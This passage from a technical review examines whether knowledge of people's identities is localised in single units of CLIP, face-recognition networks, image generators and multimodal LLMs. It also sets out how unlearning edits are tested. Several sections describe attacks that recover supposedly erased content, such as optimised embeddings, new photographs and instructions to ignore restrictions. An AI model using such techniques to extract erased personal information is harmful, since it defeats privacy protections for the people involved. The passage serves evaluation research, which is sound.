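With a correlation of 0.1, the thousand units carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and the person neuron provides most of the information. But the formula describes the worst kind of correlation, in which something irrelevant, such as the lighting, raises all the units together, just as the right person does. If some units go down for that person instead, a classifier can subtract the effect of the lighting and lose very little information. So we can't tell from the correlation between two units alone how much they duplicate each other.

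The calculation also assumes a classifier that gives each unit the best possible weight, as a well-trained probe would. When CLIP names a person, however, the caption's vector fixes the weights in advance, and they may make poor use of the weak units. An ablation could therefore stop CLIP from naming a person whom a probe could still identify easily. CLIP may have only weak units for most people, since Goh and colleagues found that the vast majority of those it recognises have no unit of their own.

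### Measurements in face-recognition networks

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) measured how identity is spread over units in a network trained specifically to recognise faces. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, they ran 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people through the network and recorded the responses of the 512 units in its second-to-last layer. They then measured how well random samples of these units could identify people, drawing 50 samples of each size.

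Identification was nearly perfect with all 512 units (AUC about 1.0). The first substantial drop came at 16 units, 3% of the layer, where the AUC was still 0.95. Even two random units gave an AUC of 0.72, well above the 0.5 expected by chance, and it hardly mattered which units were sampled.

We can use these figures to check the square-root rule from the invented example. If scores follow bell curves, each AUC corresponds to one value of the separability D. Dividing D by the square root of the number of units gives the separability per unit, which should stay constant if the units contribute independently.

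| Units kept | AUC | Implied D | D / √(number of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.58 |

It is almost exactly constant. Three rounded values are limited evidence, but units in this layer seem to add up much as independent ones would. The correlations that Parde and colleagues measured also suggest this, since they were centred on zero and 95% of them were between −0.17 and 0.17. Correlations of 0.1 greatly worsened the results in the table above because they were all positive, whereas correlations centred on zero largely cancel out.

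All 512 units responded differently to different people. Differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's activation on average, and for at least 66% in every unit. With only about six pictures per person, chance would produce some of this, but only about 16% on average in a unit that carried no information about identity.

The same units carried other information much more weakly. With all 512, a classifier identified the person's gender correctly 91.1% of the time, and accuracy declined steadily as units were removed. Predicting the angle of the face required nearly half the units, and with 32 the prediction was no better than chance. Randomly removing units from this network would therefore destroy information about the angle of the face long before it destroyed information about identity. *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde,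 Colón and colleagues, 2021), a later journal article from the same group, again compared single units with whole populations on identity, gender and viewpoint.

This result may not apply to CLIP, for two reasons. First, the network was trained to separate faces, so its last layers would be expected to fill with information about identity, whereas CLIP also has to represent dogs, flags and handwriting. Second, Parde and colleagues removed units at random, and removing the units that are best for recognising a particular person should impair recognition of that person more.

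In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) did remove units according to what the units responded to. They used VGG-16, another face-recognition network, and 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Some units responded especially strongly to one of the 50 people (single-identity units) and others to several (multiple-identity units). The researchers set units in the convolutional layers to zero and measured how well a classifier could use each layer's activations to tell the 50 people apart.

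| Units set to zero | Effect on telling people apart |
|---|---|
| All multiple-identity units | About as good as the intact network |
| All single-identity units | Similar to losing a random 10% of all units |
| Both kinds together | Similar to losing a random 30% of all units |
| A random 70% to 90% of all units | The network fails |

The network could still tell the celebrities apart well after losing every unit that stood out for a single person. This is the nearest published result to the missing CLIP experiment, but Wang and colleagues removed the units for all 50 people at once and reported accuracy over all of them, so one celebrity could have become much harder to recognise without changing the average much. The single-identity units are also not necessarily person neurons. A unit that responds to an unusual nose would count as a single-identity unit if only one of the 50 people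 had such a nose.

The study also provides evidence that not every unit carries information about identity. When the classifier had only the units whose responses did not differ significantly between people, it could not tell the celebrities apart, even when the numbers of selective and non-selective units were equal. The result was the same for cartoon versions of the faces and for a second set of celebrities. VGG-16 may therefore have many units that carry no useful information about identity, unlike the layer that Parde and colleagues studied. But the selective units are numerous and varied, and removing the few that respond most to one person leaves most of them in place.

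### Redundancy and compensation

A model can still identify a person after an ablation because of redundancy or compensation. Redundancy means that other units already carried the same information and keep behaving as before. In compensation, other parts of the network change their activity because of the ablation. Recording the remaining units before and after the ablation would distinguish the two.

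Wang and colleagues' lesion results look like redundancy. Removing the multiple-identity units caused almost no loss when the single-identity units were present. When both groups were removed, the loss was clearly larger than the two separate losses would suggest. Each group seems to compensate for the loss of the other, so testing either one alone understates its importance. The same problem affects any search that removes one unit at a time. If either of two units is enough to identify a person, removing each in turn has no effect, and the search misses both.

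In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a random 30% of the units from a single layer. Later layers still distinguished people almost as well as before, unless the removed units were in the first layer. The researchers attributed this to the network's "great plasticity", but they didn't retrain the network, so its weights didn't change, and redundancy would explain the result equally well. VGG-16's design may also help, because its last layers use dropout, which switches off a random half of their units during training and so trains the network to work with units missing.

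Gandelsman and colleagues reported compensation in CLIP's transformer encoder. Normalisation, which divides a vector by its length, is one simple source of compensation. Suppose a person neuron's contribution has length 0.6 and the rest of the image vector has length 0.8, at right angles to it, so that the whole vector has length 1. Without the neuron, the vector has length 0.8, and normalising it makes the remaining contributions 25% larger. If the other units contributed 0.184 to the right name's score before the removal, they now contribute 0.23.

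This would produce the fall from 0.31 to 0.23 in the invented Halle Berry example. The neuron had supplied 0.126 of the original score, but the score fell by only 0.08, so the drop understates the neuron's contribution. Normalisation at the output cannot return the right name to first place, though, because it raises every name's score by the same factor. The effects of normalisation inside the network are harder to predict, because later layers process the rescaled vector.

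The network can compensate more for a removed unit when more layers come after it. The Trump neuron is in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, with very little after it, so if the model could still name Trump without it, redundancy would be a likelier reason than compensation. A unit in an early layer of LLaVA's language model has up to 31 layers after it, and any of them could respond to the change.

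### Memorised pictures in image generators

In the closest comparable case, researchers removed a few units from image generators, found that knowledge of memorised pictures seemed to be gone, and then checked whether any of it remained. Reproducing a stored picture differs from recognising a person in a new one, because a generator has to draw every detail, while a recogniser only has to tell one face from another. But a memorised picture is a single fixed item, usually tied to one caption, so if any knowledge is stored in a handful of units, this should be a good candidate.

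Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding, which guides every step through the model's cross-attention layers. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, but for some prompts Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces a near-perfect copy of the same training picture every time.

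Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the units behind these copies. Their method, NeMo, has two stages:

1. It finds units in certain cross-attention layers whose activation on the memorised prompt is far from normal, at first by more than five standard deviations. It switches them off and lowers the threshold until the first step of noise removal no longer looks nearly the same for different starting noise. It also adds the most active units in each layer as it goes.
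2. It switches the units back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and keeps only those whose return would bring the copying back.

For pictures that the model had copied exactly, a median of four units were left at the end, and for 28 prompts only one was left. Switching these units off lowered the similarity between the output and the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical, and the new pictures still fitted their prompts. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers lowered the similarity only to 0.80.

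Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the units trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Two of the units were far from specific to one picture. Together they accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies, and one of them was associated with pictures of people in general.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether the pictures were really gone. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) searched for a different text embedding that would make the pruned model produce a picture again. The search starts from the original prompt's embedding and adjusts it in 50 small steps, each of which makes the pruned model slightly better at reconstructing the picture. The model's weights do not change. They also tested Wanda, which prunes individual weights instead of units. The table gives the share of pictures that the model could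 still copy in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | With the original prompt | With an optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 98% | Not needed |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Before pruning, pictures it had not memorised | 0% | 0% |

The last row is essential because an embedding contains thousands of numbers, and adjusting them enough could probably make the model draw almost anything, whether or not the picture was in the weights. But 50 steps were not enough to reproduce pictures that the model had not memorised. Those took more than 500. After NeMo, a single step recovered 73% of the memorised pictures.

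Repeating NeMo to remove the units for each newly found embedding still left the pictures retrievable. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, did remove the pictures, but it also substantially damaged the model's other pictures.

Kowalczuk and colleagues give three further lines of evidence that the memorised pictures are not local:

- **Inputs.** They began the search from 100 random embeddings, far from the original prompt. All 100 ended up producing the same memorised picture, and the final embeddings were even more spread out than the starting ones.
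- **Activations.** They compared the model's activations for these 100 embeddings. The differences were about as large as those between prompts for 100 different memorised pictures.
- **Weights.** They had NeMo and Wanda choose what to prune for each of the embeddings. The choices for two embeddings that produce the same picture overlapped about as little as the choices for two different pictures.

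The evidence from activations is weaker than it looks because it measures the average difference over a whole layer, so a few shared units could go unnoticed among many that vary for unrelated reasons. The evidence from weights addresses this problem more directly, but it also has limits. NeMo's selections appeared to overlap by over 80% in most layers, mainly because it had selected no units there, which counts as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where it found most of its units, the overlap was only about 60%. The second and third comparisons both use artificial embeddings that written prompts may never produce, so they show that the picture can be produced in other ways, but not that ordinary users would find them.

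The lesson for recognition is mostly about how researchers choose the units. NeMo correctly found the units that mattered for one prompt. A search that uses one question, such as "Who is this?", could likewise find units that connect Halle Berry's face to that question and miss whatever connects it to other questions.

### Whether it matters which part is edited

Cai and colleagues found that changing a random layer of CLIP also stopped it from naming celebrities, which gives some support to the idea that the location of an edit doesn't matter if knowledge is spread out. In more recent work on image generators, the location did matter, but what the editor did there mattered at least as much.

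Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, borrow a method from brain imaging that compares activity during a task with activity at rest. They run Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a prompt such as "parachute" and again with an empty prompt, and record how each part of the model responds throughout generation. They count a part as responsive to the concept if its two records do not correlate significantly. Their method, CeFlune, then retrains those parts so that the concept no longer appears.

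The paper calls these parts "Unit Neurons", but each is an entire matrix of weights. For the parachute, CeFlune selected six of these matrices, which together contain 11.17 million weights, so the results are not direct evidence about single units. The measured concepts are nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench. Celebrities appear only in a few example pictures, so the measurements do not cover people either.

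The controls are still useful because they vary the place and the type of edit separately. The table gives averages over the six concepts. The researchers measured recovery by keeping the prompt the same and optimising the noise that generation starts from. The quality score measures how well ordinary pictures fit their captions, and was 25.75 before any edit.

| Edit | Concept absent in normal use | Concept recovered by the attack | Quality score |
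|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the selected matrices | 96.8% | 43.5% | 24.57 |
| Retrain the same number of random matrices | 67.1% | 88.6% | 25.09 |
| Retrain random matrices with about as many weights | 74.5% | 85.4% | 25.16 |
| Set the selected matrices to zero | 87.5% | 88.3% | 21.47 |
| Replace their outputs with those for an empty prompt | 83.3% | 84.0% | 17.45 |

Retraining the selected matrices worked much better than retraining random ones, so the search did find matrices that matter. But retraining random matrices was still enough to remove the concept from most pictures in normal use, whereas before any edit it was absent from only 14.2% of pictures. An editor who tested only the selected matrices could easily have overestimated how much the search contributed.

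Setting the selected matrices to zero, which is equivalent to pruning them, removed the concept from 87.5% of pictures in normal use. Under attack, however, the concept came back 88.3% of the time, about as often as after retraining random matrices. Selecting the right matrices made the concept harder to recover only when the researchers also retrained them.

The recovery figures are probably too high as a measure of what remained in the weights. The attack starts from noise derived from a real picture of the concept, makes 30 attempts per prompt, and counts as successful if the concept appears in any of them. Against ESD, another erasure method, it succeeded 95.4% of the time when it started from this kind of noise and 60.8% when it started from random noise. The researchers did not run the attack on a model that had never learned the concept, so some successes may come from information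 the attack supplied.

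## Testing the edited model with other questions and other evidence

The attacks on image generators changed embeddings or starting noise, which requires access to the model's internals. With a multimodal LLM, anyone who can type a question and upload a picture can test an edit by asking about the person in a different way. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of such tests, IDUnlearn-Bench, and ran it on models edited with MANU, MMUnlearner and five other methods.

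### Four kinds of question

IDUnlearn-Bench contains 60 invented people. Each has 25 attributes, such as an address and a date of birth, and 24 images: six of the face, four of fingerprints, and 14 documents and pictures that link the person to others. Sun and colleagues teach a model about all 60 by fine-tuning it on about 167 direct questions per person, such as "Who is this person?" with a photograph. They then apply an unlearning method to the model, targeting either one or five people, and ask it 81 test questions about every one of the 60.

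| Family | What the model receives | What it has to answer | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | A name, face or fingerprint | A fact about the person | 42 |
| Identity access | A fact, document or image | Who the person is | 22 |
| Identity binding | Two pieces of evidence about one person | Whether they belong to the same person | 8 |
| Identity reconstruction | Several clues, including links to other people | A related person, or the relation | 9 |

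Reverse lookups, documents with the name masked, and clues given in pairs or chains appear only in the test, so a method can't pass just by blocking the training questions.

A reply counts as right if it contains the correct answer anywhere. This rule is easy to automate but lenient. A reply that lists five names passes if one of them is right, and "female" passes when the correct answer is "male", because it contains the word "male".

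The researchers tested six models: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, two of LLaVA-1.5, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. They ran three versions of MMUnlearner: one changes the language model, one changes the image encoder, and one changes both. They also ran gradient ascent, three variants of it that try to limit its damage, and R2MU, which comes from work on text-only reasoning models and redirects a model's internal representations. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when it had to forget five people.

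| Model | Forgotten: attributes | Forgotten: identity | Forgotten: binding | Forgotten: reconstruction | Others: attributes | Others: identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning anyone | 8.10% | 13.64% | 0.00% | 28.89% | 7.66% | 16.20% |
| After learning all 60 | 98.57% | 70.00% | 65.00% | 71.11% | 100.00% | 73.14% |
| MANU | 98.57% | 70.00% | 62.50% | 71.11% | 100.00% | 73.06% |
| MMUnlearner, image encoder | 19.52% | 15.45% | 10.00% | 31.11% | 62.81% | 54.88% |
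| MMUnlearner, language model | 14.29% | 20.00% | 77.50% | 33.33% | 64.03% | 58.76% |
| R2MU | 8.57% | 13.64% | 0.00% | 35.56% | 8.23% | 16.69% |

R2MU made the model forget the other 55 people as well as the five it was meant to forget, so a test of only those five would make the method look almost perfect. MMUnlearner was more selective, although the model still lost over a third of its right answers about the attributes of people it was supposed to remember. MMUnlearner did much better on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where its image encoder version reduced attribute access to 25.71% for the forgotten people but only to 93.90% for the others. How selective a method is therefore depends heavily on the model.

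### What a model scores without knowing the person

After unlearning with the image encoder version of MMUnlearner, the model scores highest on reconstruction, at 31.11%. This is close to the 28.89% that Qwen3-VL-8B scored on the same questions before it had learned about anyone. With five people there are only 45 reconstruction questions, so the difference is one right answer (14 against 13).

A fairer measure is the share of what the model learned that remains after the edit:

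remaining share = (score after edit − score before learning) / (score after learning − score before learning)

For the image encoder version of MMUnlearner on Qwen3-VL-8B, this gives:

| Family | Forgotten people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 13% | 60% |
| Identity access | 3% | 68% |
| Identity reconstruction | 5% | 80% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can often still reconstruct an identity after direct questions stop working. They point out that in eight of nine MMUnlearner results for Qwen3-VL, the forgotten people's score is higher on reconstruction than on attribute or identity access. In the 8B model, this gap seems to come mostly from different starting points. The 4B model is much better evidence. Its reconstruction score was 24.44% before it learned about anyone and 71.11% afterwards. The language version of MMUnlearner then reduced attribute access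 to 44.76%, but reconstruction stayed high at 75.56%.

A model can answer correctly about people it has never encountered. Some documents show the person's name, so the model can read it. Other answers are easy to guess. For example, 41 of the 60 people have "None" as their medication, so a right answer about medication is little evidence that the model remembers the person. Across the MMUnlearner results with five people to forget, at least one question still produced the right medication in 98.67% of cases and the right gender in 100%, but the right ID number in only 30.67%.

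The baselines also have problems. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the paper reports a reconstruction score before learning of 56.69% for one group of 59 people and 26.77% for a group of 55. The groups overlap almost entirely and the model is the same, so at least one figure is probably wrong. This matters because the scores for the forgotten people after MMUnlearner were between 46.67% and 55.56%, well above the lower baseline but below the higher one.

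A model trained on the other 55 people but not these five would be a better comparison than one trained on none of them. It would have learned the format of the questions, and that "None" is usually a safe answer. Sun and colleagues trained such a model as a reference for one of the methods, but the paper doesn't include its test scores.

An edit can also lower a model's score too much. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.22% on reconstruction before learning about the five people and 13.33% after being edited with the image encoder version of MMUnlearner. The edit seems to have either trained LLaVA to avoid correct answers about these people or damaged its ability to answer such questions.

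### A model that always answers yes

Both pieces of evidence in a binding question belong to the same person, so the right answer is always yes. A model that answers yes to everything scores 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to every pair before it had learned about any of the 60 people, and LLaVA-1.5-13B answered yes to 90.21% of the pairs. Sun and colleagues therefore exclude LLaVA from their conclusions about binding.

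Sun and colleagues do draw conclusions from Qwen3-VL, which almost never answered yes before fine-tuning. In the 2B model, all three versions of MMUnlearner sharply reduced attribute and identity access for the forgotten people, but raised binding from 42.50% to between 70.00% and 92.50%. They take this as a sign that an edit can make it easier to link two observations of one person. However, binding also rose for the people the edit was meant to leave unaffected, from 34.09% to between 54.32% and 74.32%, and a general increase in yes answers would explain both results.

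The 8B model's results are harder to explain this way. The language version raised binding from 65.00% to 77.50% for the forgotten people but lowered it from 52.27% to 30.23% for the others. However, the increase is five more correct answers on 40 questions about five people.

Adding an equal number of mismatched pairs would help to settle this. If H and F are the shares of matched and mismatched pairs to which the model answers yes, then H − F measures how well it tells the two kinds apart. A model that always answers yes scores 1 − 1 = 0. The mismatched pairs should include people who look alike, because it's easy to tell a young woman from an old man without recognising either. Strangers' faces can also be matched, so the score is evidence of recognition only if it's higher than that of a model never trained on the person.

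### Why pruning changed nothing

MANU had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. After pruning, the model gave two fewer right answers over 4,860 questions, one about a person it was meant to forget and one about somebody else. More answers may have changed, with gains and losses cancelling out. Sun and colleagues suggest that knowledge of identity is distributed rather than confined to a small set of units.

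Unchanged scores are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true, and the lesion studies of face-recognition networks also suggest it. Scores would also stay the same if MANU pruned too few units to matter, or pruned units that have little to do with any of the 60 people. Sun and colleagues write that they kept MANU's original pruning procedure, but don't give the pruning rate. They also had to convert their questions into the format MANU requires. Because MANU compares questions with and without a picture, the conversion could have changed which units it pruned.

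Other tests of MANU help to narrow this down. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports clear effects at every pruning rate tested. Li and colleagues repeated the test on the same model and benchmark, with the same number of people to forget. In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried MANU on real public figures whom Qwen3-VL-8B had learned about in pretraining. The table gives attribute access for Sun and colleagues' tests and, for the others, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a photograph and with a typed name.

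| Test of MANU | Model | People to forget | Forgotten, before and after | Others, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 2% of units pruned | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25 | 51.7% → 41.3% | 46.1% → 43.4% |
| Developers, 10% pruned | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25 | 51.7% → 32.4% | 46.1% → 37.3% |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25 | 53.6% → 52.4% | 52.1% → 52.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 | 98.6% → 98.6% | 99.7% → 99.4% |
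| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 | 98.6% → 98.6% | 100% → 100% |
| Guang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 150 | 60.2% → 58.2% | 62.2% → 59.9% |

None of the three independent groups got anything like the developers' results. The contrast with Li and colleagues is the most troubling because their set-up was so similar to the developers'. The developers' paper also contains a small inconsistency, giving two different sets of results for pruning 2% of Idefics2's units with 50 people to forget, one of which is identical to the results for 75 people.

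If pruning 2% of the units normally lowers LLaVA's score on other people by two or three points, as the developers found, a completely unchanged score suggests that the effective pruning rate in Qwen3-VL-8B was lower, or that the pruned units did very little. The LLaVA results point more towards a bad choice of units. In Sun and colleagues' test, its identity access fell by about three points for both forgotten people and everyone else, so pruning did some damage, but not specifically to the forgotten people. Guang and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on photographs fell by 4.3 points for the forgotten people and 4.7 for the others, and the score on a general test of visual ability fell from 90.07% to 82.46%.

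Testing several pruning rates, with randomly chosen units as a control, would show much more about whether a person's identity is distributed across many units. If pruning 2% of units had no effect, and higher rates reduced recognition of everyone equally whichever units were pruned, a distributed code would be a good explanation. If pruning a similarly small share of units, chosen by another method, stopped the model from recognising one person, the problem would be how MANU selects units.

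The 60 invented people are a poor test of person neurons in an image encoder. Sun and colleagues froze the encoder while the model learned about these people, so no unit in the encoder can have become a person neuron for any of them.

### Other routes to the same fact

The score for attribute access combines questions that identify the person by name, by face and by fingerprint. After unlearning with the language version of MMUnlearner, Qwen3-VL-2B could still give 24.64% of the facts it had known when the question identified the person by name, 55.07% by face and 40.58% by fingerprint. An adversary can try all three, and at least one worked for 71.01% of the facts. In the 8B model, each type of question worked for less than 16% of the facts, but at least one worked for 24.64%.

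The result also depends on whether the model is given the person and asked for the fact, or given the fact and asked for the person. Sun and colleagues took facts that the model could handle in both directions and measured how many remained after an edit with the language version of MMUnlearner.

| Model | From person to fact | From fact to person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 16.67% | 66.67% |
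| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.00% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.00% | 60.00% |

A model that no longer gives a woman's address could therefore still name her when someone enters the address. LLaVA-1.5-7B did the opposite. It couldn't identify the person from any of the facts, but it still gave 20% of the facts when asked about the person. These percentages come from only five people, and they don't exclude answers a model could get right without having learned about those people. Still, the differences are large enough that testing in one direction is clearly not enough.

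Editing only the image encoder shouldn't affect a model's answers to typed questions, but the image encoder version of MMUnlearner appears to have done so, which raises a doubt about that version. A third of the attribute questions are typed, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered nearly all of them correctly before the edit. Even if it failed every question with an image afterwards, it should have scored at least 32% on attribute access, but it scored 19.52%. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost about 26% of its correct answers to typed questions after the same kind of edit.

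Sun and colleagues attribute such effects to representations that the two kinds of input share. But shared representations can't explain how an edit confined to the encoder would affect typed questions, which never reach it. The edit may have changed weights elsewhere, or the test program may have attached a blank image to typed questions. Until someone has checked both possibilities, the comparison between the three versions is poor evidence about which part of the model an identity depends on.

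Sun and colleagues found that models usually retained more about the people they were meant to forget when there were five than when there was one, and they warn against relying on tests with one person. Part of this difference could come from a stronger edit in the one-person tests. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the language version of MMUnlearner left attribute access at 23.81% for one forgotten person and 44.76% for five. But the edit for one person also lowered everybody else's score to 68.64%, compared with 93.68% after the edit for five.

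### Asking with a photograph and asking with a name

Guang and colleagues' benchmark shows most clearly how much a result can depend on whether the question comes with a photograph or a typed name. It covers 500 public figures, with questions based on their Wikipedia biographies. Qwen3-VL-8B needs no fine-tuning because the researchers kept only questions it could already answer reasonably well. The table gives the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions after edits meant to remove everything about 150 of the people.

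| Edit | Forgotten, photograph | Forgotten, typed name | Others, photograph | Others, typed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.44% | 59.97% | 62.11% | 62.33% |
| MMUnlearner | 14.11% | 62.37% | 61.70% | 63.94% |
| Gradient difference | 13.98% | 62.28% | 62.68% | 64.64% |

(Gradient difference is the same mix of gradient ascent and ordinary training that MMUnlearner starts from, but without the mask.)

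Both edits work very well when the model is tested with photographs, and they have almost no effect on its answers about other people. But the model answers typed questions about the forgotten people slightly better than before. To answer a question about a photograph, the model has to identify the person and then recall the fact. A typed name lets it skip the first step. So the facts are still in the model, and the edits have interfered with recalling them from a photograph of the person's face.

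The model may still recognise the face, however. If the questions have four options, 14% is well below chance, so the model may be avoiding the right answers or giving unusable ones. Guang and colleagues found that MMUnlearner sometimes made the model refuse to answer, and a model could learn to refuse questions about a face it still recognises. Asking the model for the person's name and testing whether it can match faces would help show whether it still recognises the face.

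Huo and colleagues designed MMUnlearner to keep the facts about a person, so the gap between its results on photographs and typed names is intentional. According to *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), some researchers want to remove only visual knowledge of a person, while others want to remove textual knowledge as well. A high score on typed questions is a success for the first group and a failure for the second, so evaluators should state which aim they are testing.

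But gradient difference, which has no special protection for typed questions, produced the same gap. Another experiment by Guang and colleagues suggests why. They tried to use each method to remove only the sensitive facts about each person and keep the rest. MMUnlearner lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the sensitive facts from 65.31% to 35.00% with a photograph, and from 60.20% to 31.01% with a typed name. Accuracy on the other facts rose slightly in both cases.

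A likely explanation is that training finds the easiest way to make the model fail. If every question about a photograph should fail, training can break the connection between the face and the person's identity without removing the facts about the person. This no longer works when the model must still answer other questions about the same photograph, so the edit has to affect the facts themselves. If this is right, trying to remove everything about a person could leave more facts in the model than trying to remove only some of them.

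Guang and colleagues also tested whether forgotten answers came back with new photographs of the same people, reworded questions, irrelevant opening sentences, or instructions to ignore restrictions. When the aim was to remove everything about a person, new photographs were the most effective at bringing answers back, which suggests that the edits partly depended on the particular pictures used in training. The researchers measured recovery as the relative increase in the score, which can make a small recovery look large. For example, a rise from 0.16 to 0.24 in the score for free-text answers would count as a 50% increase, even though the unedited model scored 0.71.

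### A minimal set of tests

Someone who wants to judge an edit meant to remove Halle Berry could start with these tests:

1. **Name from a photograph.** Use pictures from occasions that played no part in the edit, and ask in several different ways. Count refusals separately from wrong names.
2. **Facts from a photograph.** Ask what the woman in the picture does for a living or which films she has made, without mentioning her name.
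3. **Facts from a typed name.** Ask the same questions about "Halle Berry" with no image. If the aim is only to stop recognition from pictures, these answers should survive.
4. **Name from facts.** Describe her career, or name a film and a co-star, and ask who the actress is.
5. **Face matching.** Show equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs, include actresses who look like her, and report H − F.
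6. **Chains of clues.** Ask about her through other people, for instance by showing a photograph of a co-star and asking who played opposite him in a certain film.
7. **Other people and ordinary pictures.** Repeat the tests for similar actresses, her co-stars and unrelated people, and ask for plain descriptions of images.
8. **A baseline.** For an invented person, use a model that learned about everyone else. No such model exists for Berry, but the tester can ask the photograph questions again with pictures of unknown women of similar age and appearance, and count how often Berry's answers come up anyway.

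A fact has survived the edit if any of these tests reliably produces it, so it's important to report the combined result as well as the average for each test. The number of questions also matters, because a score near 65% on 40 questions has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

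## Testing what the edited model still contains and how fast it recovers

A model can stop answering questions about a person without losing any information about them. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, demonstrated this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which they had fine-tuned on the invented people in MLLMU-Bench. Without changing the models' weights, they added a fixed pattern to the photographs, optimised so that the models would answer four questions about the person with replies like "I don't know". On 11 other questions about the same people, LLaVA then refused every time and Qwen3-VL refused 85% of the time. Both still answered most questions about visible things such as glasses. An edit to the weights could also suppress answers without removing the information, and asking more questions might never reveal this. Testers who have the model itself can also examine its activations,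 or train it a little further and check which answers return.

### Fitting a new probe after the edit

A linear probe for Halle Berry scores a vector of activations v as wᵀv, where the weights w are trained to make the score high for her pictures and low for other people's. The tester has to fit a new probe to the edited model, because a probe trained on the original model can fail even if the edit only moved the information. Suppose the edit rotates every activation vector, replacing v with Rv. The old probe now computes wᵀRv, which may be useless. A new probe with the weights Rw would compute (Rw)ᵀRv = wᵀv, which is exactly the old score.

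The probe also needs to be tested on new photographs. A vector in LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model has 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can almost always separate a few hundred pictures perfectly, even if the labels are random. In Lee and colleagues' plots, the hidden states for questions about a person's identity form one cluster per person before unlearning, whatever the question. But if all the questions about a person use the same photograph, the cluster may reflect the photograph rather than the person.

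As with questions, the result needs a control model that never learned the person. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that pictures of a forgotten class can still cluster in an image classifier's features, so a handful is enough to refit the output layer and restore recognition. This doesn't prove that knowledge of the class survived, since a probe can also learn to pick out things the model has never seen. No such control exists for Berry, but the tester can fit the same kind of probe for women the model does not know, using the same number of photographs for each as for Berry. If the probes recognise these women in 83% of new pictures on average and Berry in 84% (both numbers are invented), the model retains little information specific to her.

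An edit could even make forgotten people easier to detect. If it pushes their representations in a random direction, as MIP-Editor does, a new probe could learn that direction and use it to tell that a person was one of those forgotten.

Probes examine activations, but researchers can also test the weights. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) took a LLaVA-1.5-7B that had never learned the people in MLLMU-Bench and copied in weights from a version that had. Copying only the language model's MLP weights gave 79% of the improvement in the right answers that came from copying both MLP and attention weights. Copying only the attention weights gave 58%, so the two kinds of weights partly duplicate each other.

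Ko and colleagues used this layer copying to decide where to edit, but it could also test an edit. If an edit blocks the answer in the late layers and leaves the early ones intact, copying the edited model's early layers into the model that never knew the person would make the right answers more likely, because the late layers containing the block would not be copied. This test works only for people added by fine-tuning.

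### Faces in unedited models

A probe result on an edited model is hard to interpret without knowing how well unedited models represent faces. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers about faces with the information in their hidden states. They showed each model a picture of one man and a second picture with four faces, and asked which of the four was the same man. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also compared the hidden states for the first face with those for each of the four, and counted the trial as correct if the right face was the most similar. This method uses no trained probe. They report the score from the best-performing layer, which probably overstates slightly how well the hidden states distinguish faces.

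Half of the test used celebrities whom the model being tested could recognise, and the other half used artificial faces that no model could recognise.

| Model | Celebrities: answer | Celebrities: hidden states | Unfamiliar faces: answer | Unfamiliar faces: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1% | 97.2% | 41.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2% | 93.2% | 56.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9% | 92.8% | 65.7% | 74.1% |
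| Gemma-3-4B | 49.8% | 61.2% | 32.4% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.4% | 51.8% | 36.5% | 42.1% |

A model can be good at naming celebrities and still be poor at matching faces it doesn't know. Gemma-3-12B recognised the celebrities it was tested on, but with unfamiliar faces it was only 11.5 points better than guessing. Shahgir and colleagues argue that models match things by naming them, so a model that can name both pictures only has to compare two names. In a related experiment, teaching a model made-up names for abstract shapes made it much better at matching them.

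Some of the difference may come from the pictures. An image generator made all of them from one example per person, and it may already have learned the celebrities' faces and so drawn them more consistently. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models could not use sex or ethnicity to tell them apart, but it is unclear how well the numbers apply to other people.

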